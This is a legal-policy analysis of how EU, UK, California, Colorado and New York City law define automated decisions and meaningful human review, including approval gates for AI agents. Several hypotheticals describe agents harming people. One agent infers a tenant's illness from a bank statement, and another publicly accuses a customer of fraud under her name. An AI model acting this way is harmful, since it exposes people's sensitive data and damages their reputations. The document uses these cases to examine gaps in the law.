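In the GDPR cases, courts examine human review after someone has complained, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act is meant to make review effective beforehand. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26(2) requires the organisations that use a system ("deployers") to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Both duties have been postponed to December 2027.

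Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Psychologists usually distinguish two kinds of error that result from this bias. A person may follow a wrong recommendation, such as a fraud flag on an honest driver, or miss a problem because the machine did not point it out. Someone approving an agent's actions is at risk of both errors, since the agent proposes the action and selects what to report about it.

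Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see three weaknesses in it. The duty concerns awareness, but a person can know about the bias and still have it. The duty also falls on providers, although the bias arises in the deployer's organisation and partly from causes that providers don't control, such as reviewers' motivation and how their work is organised. Finally, an authority would struggle to prove a breach, because showing that a reviewer relied too much on a system in a given case usually requires knowing the right answer. In Uber's fraud cases, for example, the court did not have to decide whether the drivers had cheated.

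The Act requires more than awareness for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in a crowd. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match from one of these systems until at least two competent people have verified it separately. If each reviewer independently catches half of all mistakes, and either can stop the process, together they catch 75%, but they catch only 50% if the second simply agrees with the first, despite there being twice as many reviewers. Two reviewers who both start from the same software flag will fall somewhere in between, so Uber's rule of unanimity was weaker evidence of meaningful human review than it seemed.

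### Green's objection to human oversight

The policy scholar Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. He cites research suggesting that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong and often make its results worse when they override it. Green argues that if oversight doesn't work but everyone assumes it does, it lends legitimacy to faulty algorithms that an agency should perhaps not use at all, and it shifts the blame for mistakes from those who chose the system to the employee who signed off on the decision.

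The 2021 ruling fits this argument. The court accepted Uber's process simply because two employees were part of it, and no court examined what those employees did until two years later.

Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works, rather than assume that it does. The public would then have to review and approve the plan.

The best answer to Green is that a reviewer can use information the machine lacks. Much of the research he relies on compares people and algorithms on the same prediction, often from the same data. But a reviewer who phones a driver may learn that his phone was broken on the day in question, which no fraud rule could have taken into account. The consultant in the first section knows which of two clients with similar names asked for the figures. Such reviewers don't have to be better than the machine at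 its own task. A legal requirement also gives people something to enforce. Without Article 22, the three drivers would have had no ground for asking whether the review was real.

This answer works only for reviewers who have such information and the time to use it. If a reviewer sees only the score and the data behind it, Green's objection still applies, and adding the reviewer may be worse than openly admitting that the machine decides. His demand for evidence before adoption also suits agent products, because a developer can test an approval gate before release, while a court can only examine it afterwards.

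### Evidence that an agent's approver really decides

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to investigate suspected refund fraud. The agent reads the order history, writes a two-line summary and proposes closing the customer's account, which the software does only after an employee approves. This is Uber's process with a language model in place of the fraud rules. The shop's records could show whether the employee is making a real decision, but each kind of record is easy to misread.

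Refusals are the simplest thing to count. A low refusal rate may mean that the employee is inattentive, or that the agent is rarely wrong. The ambiguity shrinks if the shop also knows how often the agent is wrong. Let R be the share of all proposed actions that the employee refuses and p the share that are wrong. She cannot have refused more wrong actions than she refused in total, so her catch rate d has an upper limit:

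d ≤ R / p

If 20 of 1,000 proposed closures are wrong and she refuses 2, she has caught at most 10% of the mistakes. The limit works in only one direction. If she refused 20 closures at random, R / p would be 100%, but on average she would catch only 2% of the mistakes. (The section on Claude Code gives approval rates from real use.)

To measure the catch rate directly, the shop can mix in account closures it knows are wrong and have the software discard any that the employee approves. This avoids the problem Laux and Ruschemeier raise, that the right answer is unknown, because the shop chose the right answer for these cases. But the test cases have to resemble the agent's real mistakes. An employee who refuses to close the account of someone who has never requested a refund may still miss a customer whom the agent has confused with a neighbour.

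Time per case is mainly useful for showing that a proper review did not happen. If she approves a 500-word file after four seconds, she has not read it, since reading it takes about two minutes. But four seconds may be enough to check the recipient of an email, so the shop should compare the time with what the check requires. A long time is weaker evidence that she reviewed the case, because the prompt may have been open while she was at lunch.

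The shop should also record what was on her screen. If she saw only the agent's summary, she was judging the agent's account of the case. Baum and Laux distinguish between people who form their judgement independently of a system and people who form it through the system, and only the first can serve as an independent check. She should therefore see the order history itself, what the customer has said, and whether anyone has asked the customer. Driver 3's case differed from the other three on this last point.

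The reviewer's authority is the hardest to judge from a log, because the screen has a refuse button whether or not she is free to use it. The shop may expect her to clear 60 cases an hour, or require a written justification for refusals but not approvals. It helps to check what happened after she refused. If she refused ten closures last month, and her supervisor or a second run of the agent closed nine of those accounts anyway, she doesn't have real authority over the decision.

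## The United Kingdom's 2025 Act: a definition by principle

Since 5 February 2026, a British bank has been able to refuse the loan in the first section automatically without showing that an exception to Article 22 applies. After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law, called the UK GDPR. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* then replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles don't apply retroactively, so the old Article 22 still governs a refusal from January 2026.

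### Articles 22A to 22D

Article 22A leaves the threshold roughly unchanged. It keeps the old test of significance and defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Section 80 states this definition as a principle and does not name sectors such as lending or recruitment. It does not define "meaningful" either, but anyone deciding whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling.

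The larger change applies to decisions above the threshold. Article 22C allows them, rather than prohibiting them with exceptions, if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The government called this a "more permissive framework", according to Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making*. The bank still needs a lawful basis for using the applicant's data, but a person has to look at her case only if she asks after being refused.

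Article 22B still bans automated decisions based even partly on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, with two exceptions. The first applies when the person has explicitly consented to all the processing behind the decision. The second applies when the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or has a basis in law. Article 22B also stops organisations from basing automated decisions on a "recognised legitimate interest", a pre-approved public-interest purpose for which they need not weigh the effect on the person.

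The new structure gives companies less reason to game the threshold by adding a nominal human reviewer. In the EU, doing so can take a decision outside a prohibition, but in Britain it usually only spares the company from having to offer four safeguards. The old incentive remains for decisions that use sensitive data, because the company would otherwise face a ban.

Article 22D also lets ministers adjust the threshold through regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. These can specify that a certain kind of review is or is not meaningful, or that a certain kind of decision does or does not have a similarly significant effect, so the government can add a list to the principle at any time. The regulations may not amend the four safeguards in Article 22C, but they could exempt a whole class of decisions from those safeguards by declaring a light form of review meaningful.

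Section 80 sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An approve button would be such an opportunity, even if the officer never reads the case before pressing it. Parliament chose a different test for everyone else, which is a good reason to read "meaningful" in Article 22A as requiring more than an opportunity to approve or reject a decision.

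### What the regulator counts as a significant decision

The Act leaves the details to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection authority, which published draft guidance on 31 March 2026 and consulted on it until 29 May. The draft is only the ICO's proposed reading of the Act, because the final guidance had not appeared by mid-November. On 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Regulations in force since 12 May also require the ICO to prepare a statutory code of practice on the subject, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026), but the code had not appeared by mid-November either.

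The ICO's draft chapter on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), defines a decision as "a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis", that may influence actions or engage someone's rights. Its example is a lettings platform that analyses a person's rental history, landlords' ratings and payment behaviour, and then allows or prevents a lease. British courts need not follow the SCHUFA judgment, but a credit score would easily fit the ICO's definition, because the score only has to be capable of influencing what a lender does.

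To judge whether a decision is significant, the ICO tells organisations to consider how far it affects someone's finances, work, health, education, housing, access to essential services, reputation, behaviour or choices. This list works better as a checklist than as a threshold, because almost any commercial decision affects somebody's finances or choices. The ICO's examples are more helpful. Recommending a film is normally insignificant, but a similar technique probably has a significant effect when an online game profiles children and offers them personalised advantages to keep them playing.

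If a decision has serious effects on only some people, the ICO advises an organisation to apply the safeguards to everyone unless it is confident that it can identify those people. This is practical under the new Act, but under the old Article 22 an organisation that treated every doubtful decision as significant would have had to find an exception for each one or stop automating it.

### Five criteria for a reviewer

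The ICO's draft has five criteria for meaningful human involvement. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO uses "must" for legal requirements and softer words for good practice (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The draft uses "must" for making involvement active and for reviewing the decision before it takes effect, but only "should" for the five criteria and for keeping a record of what the reviewer did. A company that misses one criterion therefore has room to argue that its review was still meaningful.

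Reviewers should apply the criteria to every decision, so spot checks are not enough. If an insurer's system automatically rejects 2,000 claims a month, an employee who re-examines every twentieth one may learn how often the system is wrong. The other 1,900 claimants have still had a solely automated decision.

Review must also happen while the reviewer can still change the result. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software sets credit limits in real time and a person looks at a case only if the customer challenges it. The decision is still solely automated. Article 22C requires review on request as one of the safeguards for such decisions, so that review can't also take them outside the article.

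The fifth criterion is weaker than the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's approach in the Uber case. A reviewer can satisfy it by looking at the data the system used, whereas the court considered whether anyone had heard the driver's side. The ICO's example of adequate review has the same gap. A clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning, but nobody asks the employee why she was late. If the manager's review counts as meaningful, the employee also loses the right to make representations under Article 22C, which applies only to solely automated decisions.

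### Setting a rule and designing a system

A business may decide in advance which payment cards it accepts. When its software later rejects a card, the ICO considers that a person made the decision and the software only applied it. But the ICO does not consider someone who designs or builds a system that evaluates people to have taken part in the system's decisions, because design happens long before any real decision about a person, so the designer cannot alter a specific outcome.

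How much the person left undecided explains the difference between these cases better than timing alone, since the business also chose which cards to accept long before the customer arrived. Once the business has excluded a type of card, anyone can predict what will happen to every customer who presents one, but the designers of the lettings platform cannot know whom it will turn away until it has weighed each person's history.

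This distinction is useful for an agent's standing rules. With "never pay more than £50", the software compares two numbers and the language model doesn't affect the result, so the user has made the decision. With "refuse risky customers", the model has to work out what risk means, which facts matter and whether a particular customer fits, so the agent makes a new decision about each person. If a refusal has a serious effect, such as leaving someone without insurance, it is a solely automated decision even though a person wrote the instruction.

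One way to tell such rules apart is to ask whether ordinary code could apply them to recorded facts without consulting a model.

| Standing rule | What remains to be worked out | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Never pay more than £50 | Nothing | The person who set the rule |
| Refuse customers with three unpaid invoices | Nothing, if the records are right | The person who set the rule |
| Pay up to £50, or more if it is urgent | What counts as urgent | The agent, for payments above £50 |
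| Refuse customers with a fraud score above 80 | How likely the customer is to commit fraud | The system that produces the score |
| Refuse risky customers | What risk means and who poses it | The agent |

The fraud score is the easiest of these to misjudge. The score already contains an evaluation of the customer, even though the rule looks as mechanical as the payment limit and ordinary code could apply it. A person who sets the cut-off decides how cautious to be but leaves the assessment of each individual to a machine.

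Although the payment limit stops the agent from paying £60, the agent still chooses who receives smaller payments. That hardly matters when it buys stationery. But if it handles refund requests, it decides which customers get £40 back, and the user has given it no rule for that.

A company could try to exploit the distinction by turning an evaluation into fixed rules. Instead of calculating a score, a lender might refuse anyone who meets any of forty conditions, such as having moved house twice in three years or having a new employer, and then argue that its staff made every decision in advance. Under the ICO's draft, this reasoning covers only a "simple rule", and it matters whether the system evaluates personal information, so the argument would probably fail for a credit check. But the draft does not specify when a collection of simple rules becomes an evaluation.

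A fixed rule can also be applied to wrong facts. A company may decide to refuse customers with three unpaid invoices without anyone judging whether a particular customer has three. If the records confuse her with a neighbour, the refusal harms her as much as a bad evaluation would. If the system has made no decision of its own, Article 22C gives her no right to contest the result, but she can still ask the company to correct her data. This problem is worse with agents. A checkout reads the card type from the card itself, while an agent may rely on a model's interpretation of a long email exchange to determine that an invoice is unpaid. The result then depends on the model's judgement as well as the rule.

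### Employers who thought they were only getting support

Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment. Most thought their tools only supported human decisions, according to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many employers were probably making solely automated decisions with significant effects, and that they needed more safeguards than they had.

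The mistake is easy to make because employers mostly used automation early in the hiring process. Browne Jacobson's *Algorithms in the hiring room* observes that many employers will have assumed they were covered because a recruiter or manager reviews a shortlist at some point. That review does not help applicants left off the shortlist, such as the 395 applicants for the accountant's job in the SCHUFA section. The ICO therefore wants employers who rely on human involvement to apply it consistently to every candidate at the same stage.

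According to Chambers, these employers can either accept that they make automated decisions and provide the safeguards, or give a person a genuine role in every decision. For 10,000 applications at five minutes each, the second option takes more than 800 hours. Many large employers will presumably choose the safeguards, so candidates will at least learn what is happening. The ICO wrote to 16 organisations that were probably making automated decisions about candidates, and all of them promised to act on its recommendations, according to the ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026).

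These findings show that the misclassification happens, but not how often. The employers volunteered, the ICO did not audit them, and its summary gives no count of those that got it wrong. Volunteers may be more careful than other employers, which would make the problem more common elsewhere, but the ICO had no comparison group to test this.

Even so, the findings cast doubt on a figure in the ICO's own draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). In a government survey for 2024, only 1% of British businesses handling digital personal data, and 10% of the larger ones, reported automated decision-making. The ICO notes that many organisations label their systems "decision support", and infers that real use is low because people remain involved. But the survey records what businesses call their systems, so many of the employers in the recruitment study would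 have reported no automated decisions if they had answered it.

### The January 2026 report on agents

The ICO published a report on agentic AI in January 2026. In the closing chapter, *Next steps*, it stressed that the report was early thinking and should not be read as guidance. The chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* includes a standing rule much like the one above, in which a user lets an agent make purchases up to a set amount and the agent must ask permission to spend more. When agents make significant decisions about people, the rules on automated decisions apply and the organisation using them remains responsible. It must work out how people can contest those decisions and how a human can meaningfully intervene.

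It is hard to decide where a person should intervene in an agent's work. The ICO warns that agents take so many actions and decisions on the way to a goal that they could reduce the opportunity for meaningful human intervention. It gives the example of a lettings company's agent that assesses a prospective tenant using incorrect information. A future agent might draw on a vast number of data sets and add its own inferences, which would make the original error hard to find. A reviewer who sees only the final recommendation to reject the tenant has the authority to change it, but may have no way of knowing that an earlier step was wrong.

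The ICO does not yet have a settled answer. In October 2026 it asked developers and users of agents to submit evidence by 20 November on 30 points, five of them about automated decisions. One was how logging can support lawful decisions that have several stages (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*).

The January report also suggests that organisations may need supervisor agents to monitor a growing number of other agents. Such an agent might well catch mistakes that a tired employee would miss. But a supervisor agent doesn't change a decision's legal status, even if it improves the decision, because Article 22A refers to human involvement.

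An approval gate at the end of the process would miss an agent's use of sensitive data. The ICO points out that agents may infer such data even when their task doesn't call for it. Suppose an agent screens tenants by income and rent payments, which Article 22C allows with safeguards. It opens an applicant's bank statement, notices regular payments to a clinic, infers an illness and rates her as a long-term risk. The decision now rests partly on health data, so the ban in Article 22B applies unless one of its exceptions does, but the landlord may never learn that the agent used this data.

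Designers usually require human approval for actions that change something, such as sending or paying, and let agents read freely. In this case the damage begins when the agent reads the bank statement. The ICO mentions that developers can make agents ask before accessing personal information. A standing rule that blocks access to bank statements would be simpler, and the landlord could ask applicants for proof of income instead.

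### What the principle gains and what it costs

The main advantage of a general test, as the children's game shows, is that it can cover decisions a list would miss. Someone listing significant decisions would think of loans and jobs, but probably not of offering extra lives to a ten-year-old. The British test can also take account of a person's situation, so a frozen bank account counts for more when someone has no other money. And it applies to new technology without amendment. Section 80 does not mention agents, but it covered an agent that screens tenants as soon as the Act took effect.

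The drawback of a definition by principle is uncertainty, which the ICO acknowledges in its impact assessment. Organisations told the ICO that they were unclear about how the rules apply, and in one survey it cites, 34% of larger British firms named regulatory compliance as a top barrier to adopting AI. That figure covers AI rules of every kind, so it is little evidence about this definition. The advice to apply the safeguards in doubtful cases removes much of the difficulty if the decision uses no sensitive data.

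A more serious weakness is that each organisation decides for itself whether its reviewers do enough. The recruitment findings suggest even employers willing to talk to the regulator get this wrong. The error is also hard for others to notice. Article 22C requires an employer to tell candidates about a solely automated decision, but an employer that believes its software only supports human decisions will not tell them. A rejected candidate then doesn't know she could have asked for a person to look at her application, and has little reason to complain.

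Ministers could reduce this problem for particular uses by specifying under Article 22D, for example, that a recruiter's review of a shortlist is not meaningful involvement in the rejection of everyone else. Employers would be less likely to misjudge their own process, and candidates could read the rule themselves. The drawback is that someone would have to keep a list up to date, as with the list California chose to use for the decisions its regulations cover.

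## California's 2025 regulations: a definition by list

California's list of significant decisions includes housing but not groceries. From 1 January 2027, a large landlord in the state that lets software reject rental applicants will therefore have to tell them about the software beforehand, while a supermarket that lets software ban a customer will not.

The list comes from the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA). The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), the state's general privacy law for businesses, required the agency to regulate people's rights over "automated decisionmaking technology" but left it to define the term. The agency's board adopted the regulations on 24 July 2025 and they took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the CPPA's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. Businesses have another year to comply with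 the part on automated decisions.

### What the rules cover and require

A significant decision provides or denies something in one of five areas. The CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains their limits:

- financial or lending services, which include money transfers and check cashing;
- housing, unless the software looks only at whether a home is vacant and whether the payment arrived;
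- education, meaning matters such as admission, degrees and expulsion;
- employment and independent contracting, where the employment law firm Littler counts seven kinds of decision (hiring, allocation of work, compensation, promotion, demotion, suspension and termination);
- health care services.

Advertising to a consumer is not a significant decision.

The technology must also "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking", in the wording quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker. It substantially replaces a human decision if the business uses its output without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must do three things:

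- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The British regulator has similar criteria, but in its draft it says only that reviewers "should" meet them. California includes its criteria in the definition of automated decisionmaking technology, so a business whose reviewer fails any one of them is using that technology.

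Tools such as firewalls, spellcheckers, calculators and spreadsheets are exempt as long as they don't replace human decisionmaking. The CPPA's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) illustrated this condition with two uses of a spreadsheet. In one, a company runs a regression on its best managers' data and promotes junior employees who share those managers' characteristics. In the other, a manager adds up the scores that colleagues gave each employee and uses the totals to choose whom to promote. The proposal covered the first use and exempted the second, because there the software only organises people's evaluations. The agency later deleted the examples but kept the condition.

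The rules allow automated decisions, but a business that makes significant ones must assess the risks, notify people before it uses the technology, let them opt out, and explain the logic and the outcome to anyone who asks. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer, and further conditional exceptions cover hiring, admissions, work allocation and pay. The agency dropped a proposed duty to notify people after an adverse decision, so a rejected tenant has to remember a notice she may have seen weeks earlier.

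### One landlord under successive drafts

The CPPA's *Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2023) covered computation used "as whole or part of a system" to make a decision or "facilitate human decisionmaking". In March 2024, the CPPA's *Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2024) narrowed this to technology that "substantially" facilitates a human decision, meaning that its output is "a key factor". The draft's example was a score that a reviewer uses as a primary factor. The human resources association SHRM noted that the score had to be only "a" primary factor, not "the" primary factor. The formal proposal of November 2024 kept the test, but in May 2025 the agency changed "facilitate" to "replace".

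Suppose a landlord large enough to fall under the CCPA buys a score for each applicant from a screening company. One applicant scores 54 out of 100. The landlord understands what the score measures, reads his application, payslips and a good reference, and is free to accept him, but she refuses him because of the score.

The rules would have applied under the 2023 draft because the score facilitated her decision, and under the 2024 drafts because it was a key factor. Under the final text they don't apply, because she meets all three conditions for human involvement. The table adds two landlords who use the same score differently.

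| What the landlord does | 2023 draft | 2024 drafts | 2025 final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the score but decides on the references | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Reads the whole file but lets the score decide | Applies | Applies | Does not apply |
| Reads only the score | Applies | Applies | Applies |

The landlord in the middle row most resembles the banks in the SCHUFA case, so the same refusal might be a solely automated decision in the EU. The agency describes its final definition as consistent with the EU's approach, but its 2024 drafts were closer to that approach on this point.

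### What the agency removed from the list

The earlier drafts also listed insurance, criminal justice (such as the posting of bail bonds) and essential goods or services such as groceries, medicine and fuel, but the final text omits all three. It also omits the words "access to", so a decision now meets the definition only if it results in someone being given or refused a service.

For education and employment, the agency also changed "includes" to "means", which turned a set of examples into a closed list. It limited "allocation or assignment of work" to employees. The March 2024 draft had given a ride company allocating rides and setting fares and bonuses as an example of a significant decision. If the drivers are independent contractors, the final list still covers their pay but no longer covers which of them gets a ride. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had treated both as automated decisions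 in the Uber and Ola cases.

The agency gave much the same reasons for most of these changes. It said that decisions made without human involvement are the riskier use, and that a smaller scope would "simplify implementation for businesses at this time". It may widen the definitions again later. Simplicity explains why the agency shortened the list, but not why it kept lending and removed insurance.

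### The case for narrowing

Businesses had pressed for a narrower scope. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the proposal conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions. According to the law firm Freshfields, state legislators objected that the agency would exceed its authority by regulating AI in general. Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom urged caution to avoid stifling the industry.

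The CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B*, which summarises and answers comments on the revised text, shows that some businesses wanted the rules narrowed further. They feared that the rules would still reach decades-old tools for tracking safety figures or working out who qualifies for a routine bonus. One commenter wanted to cover only fully automated systems. The agency replied that the CCPA doesn't limit it to "solely" automated decisions, so by its own account the narrowing it did make was a policy choice, not a legal requirement.

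The businesses' argument is strong against the 2023 draft. Almost any software that produces information about a person can facilitate a decision about them, and people who receive a notice for every such tool will soon stop reading the notices. The argument is weaker against the 2024 drafts, which already left out minor uses. The main problem with those drafts was proving that a score was a key factor, because that depends on how much weight the landlord gave it, which she may not know herself. The best argument for the final wording is that it is easier to establish whether she opened the payslips.

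### Does the three-part standard stop nominal review?

Critics warned that a business could now avoid the rules by adding a person with "even glancing involvement", as the agency summarises their comments. They cited research on automation bias and said employers had used the same strategy to avoid New York City's hiring law (the subject of the next section). One proposal was to require reviewers to have enough time and resources as well as authority.

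The agency answered that analysing an output already includes devoting the necessary time and resources to it, and that a business cannot "self-certify out of coverage" because that would break the law. Fisher Phillips, a firm that advises employers, also tells businesses in *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies* that they can't rely on nominal human review.

This reading of the text is correct. A clerk who sees only the score and clicks "reject" hasn't analysed any other relevant information. An employee who reads everything but has orders to follow the score has no authority to change the decision. The rules therefore apply to both landlords, whatever their procedures manuals say about human review.

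A reviewer who goes through every step meets the standard even if she always follows the score, because none of the three conditions depends on whether she ever disagrees or what happens when she does. Uber's two-person fraud team would have met them on paper.

Enforcement is a bigger problem. Suppose the landlord's company handles 2,000 applications a year. Reviewing each one properly for five minutes takes about 167 hours, while opening each file for 20 seconds takes about 11. If the company decides that its 20-second reviews are enough, it sends no notice, offers no opt-out and assumes it has no duty to assess the risks of automated decisions. The agency is right that the company would be breaking the law, but as with the British employers who misjudged their own hiring tools, nobody has much reason to complain, and the agency has no document to check.

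A "sufficient time" requirement in the definition would have given investigators something easy to measure. The agency's published reply may partly serve the same purpose, because a company whose reviews last 20 seconds can hardly claim it didn't know time mattered. But a business has to find that reply in a 141-page appendix, and a court might give it less weight than the regulations themselves.

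### Colorado's two laws

Colorado also lists the covered areas but treats human review differently. Its 2024 AI act regulated "high-risk" systems that made, or were a "substantial factor" in making, a "consequential decision". SHRM thought this test could be read as similar to California's "key factor" test. On that reading, the landlord who reads the whole file but bases the decision on the score would have been covered in both states.

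Colorado's 2024 act never took effect. President Trump singled it out in an executive order in December 2025, and the Justice Department later joined a lawsuit against it by the developer xAI, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May, and the governor signed it on 14 May (Colorado General Assembly, 2026, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*). The new law drops the duties to assess systems' impact and to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and relies mainly on disclosure, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

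The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* still has a wide scope, covering education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It applies when a system's output "materially influences" a decision, meaning the output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The bill therefore covers the landlord's refusal, even though she read the whole file. It also covers an agent's ranking of job applicants that leaves most of them off a shortlist.

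In California, human review exempts a decision from the rules, whereas Colorado requires a company to explain an adverse decision within 30 days and offer "meaningful human review" on request. A company therefore gains little in Colorado by adding a nominal reviewer at the start. The reviewer must consider the available primary evidence and must not "default to the system output", a condition that California's standard lacks. But the company has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a landlord may well argue that it would be unreasonable to reconsider hundreds of refusals.

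Colorado's broader test also shifts the dispute to what counts as a minimal factor. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026) reports that the attorney general's first draft rules, in August 2026, offered both a low and a high threshold for this. The interim draft of 6 October included a presumption about material influence. The US Chamber of Commerce asked the state to narrow this presumption in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), while the privacy group EPIC and two other organisations wanted stronger rules. Colorado's law is due to take effect on the same day as California's compliance deadline, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the two states' thresholds as "vastly different".

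### What a list gains and what it costs

A list mainly saves people from judging each case. Suppose a cinema chain uses forty automated systems. Someone in its legal department can go through them in an afternoon and cross off those that set ticket prices, recommend films and allocate seats, leaving perhaps the software that hires staff and assigns their shifts. Under the British test, that person would have to weigh the effects of each system separately.

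A list also shows what lawmakers have given up. When California removed insurance from its list, everyone could see the change and object, whereas a regulator that quietly reads "significant effect" more narrowly is harder to catch. But lobbyists can get a whole industry removed from a list by having one word deleted, which they can't do with a general principle.

The obvious drawback of the list is its gaps. If a supermarket's agent reads a disabled customer's refund requests, decides that she is cheating and closes her delivery account, she may have no other practical way to buy food. The earlier drafts would probably have covered this decision, but the final list does not, however much it affects her life.

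Lists also become outdated. Almost four years will have passed between the agency's first request for comments, in February 2023, and the compliance date. One commenter worried that the definition could cover AI agents that automate routine business functions. The agency replied that the rules apply to such agents only when they make significant decisions about consumers. An agent that screens tenants is therefore covered without an amendment, but a new kind of harm is not covered until the agency adds an item to the list.

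When a law defines covered decisions by list, people can game the threshold by relabelling what they do. A landlord could use a score to choose who sees an advert for a flat, instead of using it to reject applicants. Low scorers would never hear about the flat, so nobody would refuse them housing, and California's list excludes advertising. Similarly, a lender could try to use Colorado's exclusion for fraud prevention by describing part of its credit check as a search for suspicious applicants. California prevents this kind of relabelling for tools, because even a spreadsheet loses its exemption if it does the work of a human decision-maker, but the advertising exclusion has no such condition.

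An agent can also cause serious harm without deciding whether anyone gets a service. Suppose a customer complains about a late parcel in an online review, and the shop's agent finds three earlier refunds in her file and replies, under her full name, that the shop suspects her of fraud. Her employer may read the reply, but no item on California's list applies because the agent hasn't refused her a loan, a home, a school place, a job or medical treatment. The British test might cover the reply, since the ICO's draft counts effects on reputation, but only if the reply qualifies as a decision.

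If a designer copied California's five areas into an agent's standing rules, the agent could post this reply without approval. A list of operations that included "post publicly" would require approval for the reply, whatever business the shop was in.

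## New York City's hiring law: a threshold employers apply to themselves

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) was the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. Whether the law applies depends on how much weight a company gives the software's scores of job applicants, and each company judges that for itself. If two companies in the city buy the same software, the law may apply to only one of them.

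### What the law requires, and of whom

The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or AI to score, classify or make recommendations about candidates for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool.

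The auditor compares how often the tool favours people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a bad result can keep using the tool.

The law also does not entitle anyone to a human decision. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process if there is one, but under the city's rules employers need not provide one. The role of human judgement in a decision affects only whether the law applies.

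On that point the law itself is fairly broad. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", which could plausibly include a score that a recruiter reads before an interview. The DCWP's rules of April 2023 narrowed the phrase to three situations:

- the employer relies solely on the tool's output and considers nothing else;
- the employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
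- the employer uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's decision.

The rules do cover the early stages of hiring. In one of their examples, an employer that uses a tool to screen CVs needs an audit even though the tool doesn't make the final hiring decision. A New York employer therefore can't rely on a final interview, as many British employers seem to have done.

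The second situation is odd because it depends on how the score ranks among the criteria rather than on its share of the total weight. An employer that gives the score 20% of the weight needs an audit if eight other criteria get 10% each, but an employer that gives it 50% does not if the interview gets the other 50%. California's 2024 drafts, by contrast, would have covered a score that was only one key factor.

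*Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners who worked with the law. It concludes that industry lobbying narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. Auditors have a stake in the law's scope because they earn more if more tools need audits, but employers' lawyers read the rules the same way. Proskauer, a law firm, noted that the final version broadened the technical description of the tools while keeping the "narrow definition" of substantial assistance.

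### 391 employers and 18 audits

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for the required documents in autumn 2023 as job-seekers would. The researchers mostly chose employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates. Each student spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, and the researchers then checked the students' findings.

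Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit and 12 (about 4%) had posted a notice.

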